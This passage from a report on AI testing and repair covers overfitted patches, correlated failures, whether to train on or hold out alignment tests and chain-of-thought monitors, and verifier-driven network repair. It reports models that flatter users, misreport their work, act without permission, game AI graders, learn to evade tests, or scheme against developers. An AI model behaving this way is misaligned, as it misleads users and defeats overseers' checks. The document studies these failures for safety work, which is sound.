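Other studies have found quite different rates of overfitting. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports rates of 17 to 26 per cent for SWE-agent, which decides its own steps, and 4 to 5 per cent for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure. Ahmed and colleagues also used Agentless for their first patches and found much higher rates, but they used different tests and counted differently. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis which found that overfitted patches had inflated published scores by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

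A poor test can also reject a correct patch. Earlier benchmarks for generated tests checked only whether a test failed on the faulty program and passed on one reference solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures whether tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones from a range of coding agents. Before relying on held-out failures, a developer can check them in a similar way, by confirming that models known to behave well pass and models with the fault fail.

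### Separate people make similar mistakes

A team that never sees the failing case is independent in the everyday sense, but statistical independence is a stronger condition. Two models fail independently only if learning that one has failed on an input makes the other no more likely to fail on it. A revised model may not meet that condition, because its developers and training data are probably similar to those of the original model.

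Knight and Leveson tested the stronger condition on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

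Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

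If program *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of the inputs and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *pᵢ*) − ∑ᵢ *pᵢ* ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − *pⱼ*),

which is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this gives about 126 inputs in a million. They found 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

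Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one student checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame for the errors they examined.

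In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

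Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, which averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. So a vote can remove most errors that only one program makes, but not an error that most of the group shares.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of voting on a broader set of 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the benefit expected from independent failures, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. The figure was below 30 per cent when one model had written the whole group.

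A new team revising the browser agent could easily leave the same gap in its training examples as the old team did, even without seeing the resignation email. Similarly, if one language model helps write both the training examples and the tests, it may leave the same attacks out of both, making the agent look safer than it is. Using different models should reduce these shared gaps, though Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that many will remain. A developer also can't easily show that the overlap is negligible. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

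### What aviation separates

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more rigorous verification when a failure could have more serious consequences. It also requires developers to meet some objectives "with independence". According to *DAL A*, an online guide to the software levels in the earlier DO-178B, this means that the person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code cannot be the person who wrote it.

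The aviation industry has needed further guidance on what independence means in practice. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* notes that the standard leaves the term largely undefined and refers readers to CAST-26, a position paper by an international group of certification authorities. EUROCAE (2024), a European aviation standards body, has published a paper clarifying the independence criterion for just one objective in DO-330, the related standard for software tools. A laboratory that promises independent testing of its models should likewise specify who is barred from which tasks.

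The aviation rule separates people, but it allows the tester to show the programmer the exact input that failed. There is little reason to forbid this with ordinary code, because a reviewer can read the correction and see whether it removes the cause or only handles that one input. Nobody can yet read a large neural network's weights this way, so the developer of a trained model has to separate information as well as people. The testers should hold the sealed failures and decide how much to release, and they should not report to whoever is responsible for the repair.

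Matching the strictness to the stakes carries over more directly. It may be sensible to show the engineers every failure of a low-risk product with few known failures, but if a model could do serious harm, the developer should withhold more of the failures from them and accept a slower repair. The testers can first share only the suspected cause, and show the engineers the full case only if a revision based on that diagnosis still fails on it. By then, the case has already served as a test, by showing that the diagnosis was wrong or the revision inadequate.

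## Choosing between repairing the model and starting again

Once engineers know that a model has failed, they can change it or discard it and train another. The main argument for discarding it is that passing a test is stronger evidence that a model works if nobody trained the model to pass that test. The drawback is that engineers may throw away a model that is good at almost everything else.

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, quantified this argument in March 2025. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on alignment training, returns to it ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought"). A model is aligned here if it really pursues what its developers intend. A misaligned model may still look good on a test.

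### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, 10 per cent of which would produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. But when a misaligned model fails, a small change to its weights is enough to make it pass while it stays misaligned. The resignation email from the browser-agent example is a test of this kind.

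The developer could train one model after another, discard each one that fails and keep the first that passes. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned candidates, 90 would also pass. So a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, up from 10 per cent before the test.

Alternatively, the developer could penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. The easiest way to avoid the penalty may be the small change that leaves the model misaligned. If that happens every time, all 1,000 candidates pass but only 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing candidate is aligned stays at 10 per cent. MacDermott thinks this is roughly what would happen, but concedes that it doesn't strictly follow from the set-up, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

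MacDermott likens the two approaches to two ways of finding a French speaker. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering a large prize for the translation, the first person to claim it may have looked it up.

Rejection takes more training runs. Only 18 per cent of candidates pass, so the developer needs 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 runs on average, and may need many more. If the developer can do only three runs, the chance of getting at least one passing model is 1 − 0.82^3, or about 45 per cent. It takes 12 runs to raise that chance above 90 per cent.

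### When training on the test can still be better

MacDermott's comparison assumes that the penalty teaches models to pass without making any more of them aligned. Critics replied that training on a test might do both, and that what matters is the net effect. This is easiest to see with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Bayes' rule then gives

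odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (*a* / *m*),

where *a* is the chance that an aligned model passes and *m* is the chance that a misaligned one does. The fraction *a*/*m* is called the likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a 50 per cent chance.

The rule holds whether or not the developer trained on the test. Training on the test will usually lower the likelihood ratio, because misaligned models get better at passing. It may also raise the base rate, the share of candidates that are aligned before anyone tests them.

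Suppose, for illustration, that training on the test raises the base rate of alignment from 10 to 40 per cent. Aligned models now always pass, but misaligned models pass half the time, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2. The odds that a model that passes is aligned are 40/60 × 2 = 4/3, a probability of 4/7, or 57 per cent. The share of candidates that pass is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the developer needs only about 1.4 runs on average. Although the test is now much worse, the developer ends up with a model that is more likely to be aligned, after about a quarter as many runs.

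If training had raised the base rate only to 20 per cent and damaged the test just as much, a model that passed would have had a 33 per cent chance of being aligned, and a developer with the means to reject the model and start again should have done that instead. With a likelihood ratio of 2, training must raise the base rate to one third for repair to break even with rejection.

| Strategy | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs |
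|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject failures, never train on the test | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on the test, and models only learn to evade it | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Train on the test, with a small rise in alignment | 20% | 2 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Train on the test, with a large rise in alignment | 40% | 2 | 57% | 1.4 |

A developer cannot observe the base rate, because they cannot tell directly which models are aligned. If they could, they would not need the test. They can observe the pass rate, but in the table it rises whether training produces aligned models or only evasive ones. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs another test that played no part in training.

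Training a model on a test may really improve its alignment if it happens while the model is still too weak to evade the test. The training may push the model towards honest behaviour that may persist as it becomes more capable. If the model can already fake a pass, the same training may only teach it to fake more reliably.

A badly chosen test can even have a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that aligned models are less likely to pass it than misaligned ones. Suppose a developer rewards models for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly honest model with some small faults will admit to them and lose marks, while a dishonest one can keep quiet. A pass would then be evidence against alignment, and the developer would do better to accept the first model it trains without testing it.

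### When the attempts share a fault

In MacDermott's example, each new candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, however many have failed before it. Real attempts are unlikely to be this independent. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, for example, did not fail independently.

Suppose instead that alignment might be moderately hard or might be beyond every idea on the list. In half of possible worlds, each idea works 20 per cent of the time, and in the other half, none ever works. The average is still 10 per cent and the test is as accurate as before, so if the first candidate passes, its chance of being aligned is still 50 per cent. But suppose that five candidates fail and the sixth passes.

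1. In a world where the ideas sometimes work, a candidate passes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and fails with probability 0.74. In a world where they never work, it passes with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.9.
2. Five failures in a row have a probability of 0.74^5 ≈ 0.222 in the better world and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.590 in the worse one. The two worlds were equally likely to begin with, so the chance of being in the better one is now 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.590) ≈ 0.273.
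3. The chance that the sixth candidate is aligned and passes is 0.273 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.049. The chance that it passes at all is 0.273 × 0.26 + 0.727 × 0.1 ≈ 0.144.
4. Given that it has passed, the chance that it is aligned is 0.049 / 0.144 ≈ 0.34.

The sixth candidate has about a 34 per cent chance of being aligned, although it passed the same test. After ten failures, the eleventh would have about a 19 per cent chance.

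This also changes what the developer should expect before starting. In the better world, 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent, of passing models are aligned. In the worse world none are, but a developer who keeps training will still find one that passes. Averaged over both worlds, training until a model passes produces an aligned model about 35 per cent of the time, not 50, and takes about 6.9 runs.

Each rejection is evidence about the training method as well as the model. Trying again with new random starting weights makes sense if the failure was bad luck. After several failures, it is probably better to try an approach that changes whatever the failed attempts had in common. Early runs can be worth doing just to compare training methods, with no intention of releasing the resulting models.

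### Weak tests and expensive runs

The figures so far are optimistic estimates of how common aligned models are and how well the test detects them. If only 1 per cent of candidates are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/99 × 2 = 2/99. That is a chance of about 2 per cent, up from 1 per cent before the test, so rejecting the models that fail has achieved very little.

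Combining several weak tests can help, because the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply. Seven tests with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 128, enough to raise a 1 per cent base rate to 56 per cent. But the tests' errors must be independent, and a model that produces a misleading result on one test may well do so on the others.

Better testing also can't make aligned models more common. If *b* is the base rate of aligned models and the developer wants a passing model to have probability *q* of being aligned, at most a share *b*/*q* of candidates can pass, so the developer needs at least *q*/*b* runs on average. For a 50 per cent chance, that means at least 50 runs at a base rate of 1 per cent and at least five at 10 per cent, however good the test is. MacDermott's imperfect test comes close to the five-run minimum.

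Few developers could discard 50 large training runs, and some could not discard one. If a developer can afford only one run and will have to use whatever it produces, the reliability of the test matters less than the chance that the first attempt is aligned. That favours putting everything that might help into training, including measures that would otherwise be good tests.

A developer who rejects a model can return to a version saved before the fault appeared and redo only the later stages. This requires less training than starting from scratch, but the new candidate inherits every fault in the saved version, so its failures will be more closely related to the old model's than those of a model trained from scratch. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the chance of success on the next try depends on how far back the developer goes and how much the tests revealed about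 the cause.

Testing early saves money in a similar way. If the developer could run MacDermott's test after the first tenth of training, the 4.6 candidates rejected on average would use only 0.46 of a full run, and the total would fall from 5.6 runs to about 1.5. The early test may also be harder to evade, because the model is less capable at that stage. The saving depends on the model's values being largely settled by then. Later training can still misalign a model that passed early, so the developer needs another test at the end.

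### Two models that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI rejected an update it had already released to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, but it made the model's responses sycophantic, or too focused on pleasing the user. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

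OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

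The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour and in its A/B tests, which gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users who liked the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

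Part of the problem may have been that training and testing relied on similar evidence. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and the A/B tests also used those ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so a sycophantic model could score as well as a better one on such a test, or higher. In the terms used above, the likelihood ratio for sycophancy was probably close to 1 and may have been below it. In its early diagnosis, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

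OpenAI rejected the update quickly because it still had an earlier version that users had found acceptable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, then announced plans to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in feedback and to refine training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. Neither this nor OpenAI's later account mentions training on the sycophantic replies themselves, so the planned changes were closer to independent revision than to direct repair. OpenAI also said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

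In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was deceptive. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models instead.

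Throwing the model away and starting again may have taken less time than one would expect. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on GPT-6.1's predecessor, describes GPT-6.1 as a model that could be trained largely within a week. If that is right, a developer in OpenAI's position could reject several models and start again each time, at least where time is the main constraint.

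The next candidate was not obviously free of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a section on a deception test. Ten days later, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the new Astra went beyond what users had asked for and was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. He concluded that it "seems pretty misaligned". This is one reviewer's impression rather than a measurement, but we would expect such a result if successive models share the cause of a fault.

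### Which measures to train on and which to reserve

Developers have many ways to measure whether a model behaves well. They can train on some and keep others for deciding whether to reject the result. In 2026, researchers disagreed about which to use for training, especially over interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings instead of its output.

Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on a model's output, so Nanda sees no reason in principle not to train on its internals too, which might show whether the model did the right thing for the right reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether this would make models safer or only make the tools for reading their internals less reliable.

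The usual objection is that interpretability should be the "held-out test set for alignment". Training against a monitor, a system that watches a model for signs of misbehaviour, can hide the misbehaviour rather than remove it, and the developer then loses the means of noticing it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen, who also worries about incentives and expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. Schoen thinks the laboratories should instead have to show that it does not.

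Nanda replies that interpretability covers many tools, and that training against one may leave others usable. A developer who trains against one fixed detector can probably build a new one afterwards to test the model. Repeatedly rebuilding the detector during training is riskier, because the model may develop internals that no detector of that type can read. Nanda also doubts that today's interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as the final test.

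Both sides want at least one test to still work after training, and they disagree mainly about how easy that is to achieve. That depends on how much the tests' failures overlap, since a test held out of training is of little use if it misses the same misbehaviour as the tests used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends assembling a varied set of tests, training on some and reserving others that fail in different ways. Researchers still know little about which tests fail together, so it is hard to follow this advice with much confidence.

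In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The methods improved several public safety benchmarks at once, and the best ones also reduced the failures on a benchmark held out of training and in longer test conversations. This suggests that repair now succeeds more often for these kinds of failure. The evidence is weaker for a model that conceals its aims, since such a model might pass the held-out tests too.

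The choice also depends on the type of failure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is fairly open to training away careless work and cheating on tasks, preferably by identifying the general principle the model broke and teaching that, instead of penalising each bad output. For scheming, where a model deliberately deceives its developers to pursue its own aims, the essay's advice is probably not to deploy the model at all. This seems right, because a schemer has a motive to pass the next test, which would make a pass after repair especially hard to trust.

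Developers do not always fully separate the two sets of measures. After Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic seemed to have run the same tests on many versions during training, used the results to guide training, and stopped when enough tests passed, so the released model might be just a "lucky roll". Two co-authors of Anthropic's report disputed parts of this. They said the tests changed during the work, and that they gave more weight to tests whose results had influenced training less. But one of them acknowledged that the separation was not completely strict, and that there was no test they had deliberately ignored until the end.

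nostalgebraist suggested that some tests should give feedback much less often, and ideally only once, when the work is finished. But if the model fails, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and the final test then starts to guide training like any other, unless the developer has held back a fresh one.

A fresh test is also useful when the model has passed. In MacDermott's example, half of the models that pass are misaligned and passed by luck. If the developer gives a passing model another test that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, a second pass again multiplies the odds of alignment by 9, which raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent.

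## Running the repair loop when a verifier can check every input

A verifier can check a repaired model on every input the specification covers, so the developer does not have to estimate how likely the model is to be sound. The main uncertainty is whether the repair loop will ever produce a model that passes.

### Filling the holes in a program

The loop is easiest to follow in program synthesis, where it began. Solar-Lezama and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a string of bits and returns a string with a single 1 in the position of the input's rightmost 0. The programmer knows the general form of a fast solution. It adds a constant *a* to the input and flips every bit of the result, then adds a constant *b* to the original input, and keeps only the 1s that the two results share. The programmer leaves *a* and *b* as holes for a solver to fill.

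With three-bit strings, there are 64 ways to choose the two constants. The solver starts with one random input, and the loop might run as follows.

| Round | Inputs the solver must handle | Choices that handle them | Solver's choice | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 9 | *a* = 2, *b* = 3 | 001 gives 100, but should give 010 |
| 2 | 000, 001 | 3 | *a* = 4, *b* = 1 | 011 gives 000, but should give 100 |
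| 3 | 000, 001, 011 | 1 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | Correct on all eight inputs |

The solver never sees the other five inputs, but the verifier checks them all before the loop stops.

This loop must end because the number of inputs is finite. Each new candidate handles all the earlier counterexamples correctly, so the verifier never returns the same one twice. If the input has *m* bits, the verifier runs out of possible counterexamples after at most 2^*m* rounds. The loop must also end if the number of candidates is finite, because each counterexample rules out at least the candidate that failed on it.

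The loop can also end without a program. If no choice of constants handles all the inputs collected so far, then none can meet the full specification. The programmer then has to reject every candidate of this general form and try a different form.

These limits are a poor guide to how long the loop takes in practice. One of Solar-Lezama and colleagues' test programs reverses a string of 64 bits, which has about 18 quintillion possible values, and the loop needed 59 rounds. In their largest test, the solver filled in 32,768 unknown bits of the lookup tables for an encryption program, which took 655 rounds and about 79 minutes. Across the tests, the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits and depended little on the number of possible inputs.

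There is also a minimum number of counterexamples needed to guarantee success. Jha and Seshia relate it to the teaching dimension of a set of programs, which is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the correct program may need to distinguish it from all the others. For a finite set of candidates, no choice of counterexamples can guarantee success with fewer.

### When there are infinitely many candidates

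The method is now usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), as in Solar-Lezama (2012), *Program sketching*. Many later versions search an infinite set of candidates, so the counting argument does not apply to them.

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives general conditions for a loop of this kind. The learner must propose only candidates that agree with all the evidence so far. The teacher, usually a verifier, must respond to a wrong candidate with evidence that rules it out without ruling out any correct one. The loop then never repeats a wrong candidate, but it might still run forever.

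One way to make the repair loop finish is to rank the candidates by complexity, so that only finitely many are at least as simple as any given one, and always propose the simplest that fits the evidence. If a correct candidate exists, the learner will reach one, because only finitely many others can come before it and the learner never proposes the same wrong one twice. As Löding and colleagues point out, this works even if the teacher answers only yes or no. Yes-or-no answers are also enough when the set of candidates is finite.

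The loop doesn't always need the details of a counterexample to end, but they can make it much faster. The encryption tables had 32,768 unknown bits, so there were 2^32,768 possible ways to fill them. A solver told only that its candidate failed would rule out one possibility at a time, whereas a single counterexample can rule out a vast number.

Löding and colleagues also describe a strategy that does depend on the details. Suppose the learner is looking for an interval of whole numbers, possibly infinite in either direction, and the answer is 2 to 7. The learner first proposes the empty interval, which forces the teacher to name a number that belongs, say 5. From then on, the learner proposes the largest interval that fits the evidence, starting with all whole numbers. If the teacher replies that 20 does not belong, the learner proposes everything up to 19. Only finitely many whole numbers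 lie between 5 and 20, so the upper end can move only finitely many times before it reaches 7. The same is true of the lower end.

Jha and Seshia asked whether some kinds of counterexample are more useful than others. In their model, the learner also receives a stream of correct examples and must eventually settle on the right program. They compared verifiers that return

- any counterexample;
- the smallest counterexample, such as the shortest run of a program that goes wrong;
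- only counterexamples smaller than some correct example already seen, as when engineers simulate a system for no longer than its longest known good run.

A learner that can remember everything can learn exactly the same classes of programs from the smallest counterexamples as from arbitrary ones. The method becomes strictly weaker if the verifier can return only counterexamples smaller than a known correct example.

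When the learner can store only its current candidate and a fixed amount of other information, the smallest counterexamples still have no advantage over arbitrary ones. But the restricted verifier now lets the learner learn some classes of programs that it can't learn with the other verifiers, although it fails on some that it can learn with them. This advantage probably arises because the restricted verifier keeps track of the correct examples so far, so its answers carry information that the learner has had to discard. A developer who trains a model only on the latest counterexample has a similar memory problem, and old failures may return.

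### The same loop for a neural network

In theory, the weights and inputs of a neural network can vary continuously, so each has infinitely many possible values. A computer stores them with limited precision, which makes the number of possibilities finite but still too large to check one by one. For example, an aircraft network with five 32-bit inputs has 2^160 possible combinations of input values, or about 10^48.

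Boetius and colleagues treat repair as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for all the weights of the network, *X* for the inputs that the specification covers, and *f* for a score that is zero or more exactly when the output is acceptable, like the one given earlier for property 8. The task is to

minimise *J*(θ) subject to *f*(net_θ(*x*)) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *X*.

*J* measures how badly the network performs its ordinary task. It could be the error on the training set, or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Without *J*, the repair could produce a network that always advises "clear of conflict", which satisfies property 8 but never advises a turn.

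This problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input. The loop replaces them with a short list that grows as needed.

1. Find weights that minimise *J* while giving acceptable outputs on every counterexample in the list. At the start the list is empty, so this is ordinary training.
2. Run a verifier to find the input in *X* with the lowest value of *f*, which is the worst counterexample if there is one.
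3. If the lowest value is zero or more, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

If the loop stops, the network is safe and is the best safe network by the measure *J*. Its weights were the best available under a few of the constraints, and the verifier has shown that they also satisfy the rest, so adding those constraints cannot produce anything better. In practice, the training in step 1 may find weights that are only better than similar ones, and the final network is then only the best among similar safe networks.

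Boetius and colleagues could prove that the loop always stops only for much simpler models than the ones developers usually want to repair.

| Model | Inputs covered | Counterexample used | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, including linear regression | A bounded region with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| A linear classifier or a single neuron | A box | Worst | Yes |
| An ordinary neural network | A bounded region | Worst | Open |
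| A neural network | An unbounded region | Worst | No |
| Any of these models | Any of these regions | Arbitrary | No |

The first two results also require the specification to set a linear limit on the output. A "no" means the loop runs forever in at least one case, but it may still finish in many others.

For a linear model, the worst counterexample can always be found at a corner of the region, because the output changes at a constant rate in each direction. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so a single linear requirement can produce at most 32 counterexamples. A neuron's output is not linear, but it never switches between rising and falling when only one input changes. From any counterexample, one can therefore move each input in turn to one end of its range without making the violation smaller, and finish at a corner.

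In a network with many neurons, the worst counterexample may lie anywhere inside the region, and it can move when the weights change, so there is no finite list of corners to check.

With unbounded inputs, the loop can even move away from the answer. Take a tiny network with one adjustable weight θ, whose score is

*f* = max(0, θ − *x*) + max(0, −θ) − 1,

and suppose that *J* = max(0, −θ), so that training prefers weights of zero or more. At θ = 0, the input *x* = 0 is a worst counterexample. The best repair is to raise θ to at least 1, but then *x* = 1 fails, and raising θ to 2 makes *x* = 2 fail. The loop can continue like this for ever, although θ = −1 would satisfy the specification on every input. Each repair is the best one for the counterexamples in the list, and the list never shows that θ has to be negative.

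Real specifications usually cover a bounded range of distances, speeds or pixel values, so the open case matters most. Two papers from 2024 leave it unresolved. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of ending. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin accept that the loop may run forever but argue that it should end with high probability, because a large enough network can satisfy the property and, by learning theory, can learn it from a finite number of examples. This argument falls well short of a proof. The theory assumes examples drawn at random, which the verifier's counterexamples are not, and it allows a small rate of error, whereas the loop continues if even one error remains. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a firm guarantee to future work.

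### A repair that never reaches the answer

The last row of the table matters because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues use a model simple enough to repair by hand to show what can go wrong.

The model takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs θ − *x*. The specification requires the output to be zero or more for every *x* in that range, and the developer wants θ to be as close to zero as possible. The answer is θ = 1, because any smaller value gives a negative output at *x* = 1.

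Training starts at θ = 0, where every *x* above zero is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns 1/6. The smallest repair is to set θ = 1/6, which gives an output of exactly zero at that point. The verifier next returns 1/4, and θ rises to 1/4. Then it returns 3/10, then 1/3, and in general

*x*_N = 1/2 − 1/(*N* + 2)

in round *N*. Each of these is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it, and each repair removes it. After 1,000 rounds, θ is about 0.499. It gets ever closer to 1/2 but never reaches it, so the model goes on failing for every input from 1/2 to 1.

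A verifier that looked for the worst counterexample would return *x* = 1 in the first round, because θ − *x* is lowest there. The developer would set θ = 1, and the next check would prove the model correct.

This is compatible with Jha and Seshia's finding that the smallest counterexamples had no advantage over arbitrary ones, because Jha and Seshia asked whether any learner could succeed, and their inputs were whole numbers. Boetius and colleagues study one particular learner, which always chooses the repair that minimizes its objective, and their inputs can approach a limit such as 1/2 from below.

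The developer can prevent this by requiring a small margin. Suppose each repair must make the output at least 0.01 at every counterexample in the list, while the verifier still checks only that the output is zero or more. Each new counterexample is larger than the current θ, so each repair raises θ by more than 0.01, and the loop ends within 100 rounds whatever counterexamples the verifier returns. The drawback is that θ may finish slightly above 1.

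The same idea works for neural networks on a bounded region if the weights stay within fixed limits, because this limits how quickly the score *f* can change as the input moves. After a repair, *f* is at least the margin at every old counterexample but below zero at any new one, so the new one must be at least some fixed distance from all the others. Only finitely many points can fit in a bounded region at that spacing, so the loop eventually either finds a safe network or reaches a list of counterexamples that it cannot repair. This leaves open the case where repairs have no margin or the weights can grow without limit.

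This guarantee is no use for planning, though. If *f* can change by 100 for each unit that the input moves, and the margin is 0.0001, the counterexamples can be as little as a millionth of a unit apart. A five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 has room for about 10^30 of them.

### How the loop performs in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the choice of counterexample matters in practice. They repaired 34 aircraft networks that violated property 2, along with some smaller networks. They also repaired a network that reads handwritten digits, in 50 separate tasks that each required it to classify 25 particular images correctly even after small changes to the pixels. They ran each repair with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample and with a version of it that searched for the worst one.

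Using the worst counterexamples usually reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took so long that the repair was slower overall in most cases for the aircraft and digit networks. Within three hours, repair succeeded on all 34 aircraft networks with the verifier that stopped early, compared with 28 with the one that looked for the worst counterexamples. On the smallest networks, the two seldom differed much in time.

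The failed repairs either ran out of time or reached a set of counterexamples that the training step could not remove. None looked like an endless loop. This may be partly because the training step required a margin of 0.0001. An ordinary verifier also seems unlikely to return a sequence as unhelpful as the one in the worked example.

A falsifier can save more time. In some repairs, Boetius and colleagues first used a falsifier that changes an input step by step to make the violation worse, and ran the verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples. On the digit network, this combination was the fastest method in 70 per cent of the tasks, and the early-stopping verifier alone was fastest in 26 per cent. The falsifier was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and it sometimes found worse violations, which could also reduce the number of rounds. The verifier often found a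 few counterexamples that the falsifier had missed.

On the aircraft networks, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier ran about ten times as fast as the verifier on these networks, but it saved less time than that speed would suggest because it sometimes led to extra rounds or made the final checks slower. A developer would benefit from trying a falsifier on a few repairs before relying on it.

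The theory was most directly useful for linear models. Boetius and colleagues repaired database index models that predict the position of a number in a sorted list. The worst error of such a model is always at one end of a range, so they could write down all the constraints at the start and solve the problem once, without a loop. With this method, 72 per cent of the models met a requirement to be within 100 places of the right position, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for two methods that used the loop for a few rounds. Apart from a small allowance for rounding errors, the direct method fails only when no linear model can meet the requirement, so developers know to choose a different kind of model for the other 28 per cent.

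Zavatteri and colleagues ran the loop on small networks that judge which tasks are suitable for a household robot in a given situation, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks. One rule was that mopping the floor must be the least suitable task when a child is within 0.6 metres. Another compared how suitable mopping was near a person and near an animal. In each round, they trained a network from scratch on the original data plus corrected examples based on the counterexamples. For all 30 combinations of rule, network and training speed, the loop ended with a proof that the network obeyed the rule, after 2 to 136 rounds.

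Enforcing the rule about children took 16 to 65 rounds and hardly affected the networks' error on ordinary test cases. The other rule usually took fewer than 12 rounds, but the longest run lasted more than 14 hours and raised the error from 0.060 to 0.161. So a repair loop can make a network satisfy a rule but leave it much less accurate on ordinary cases.

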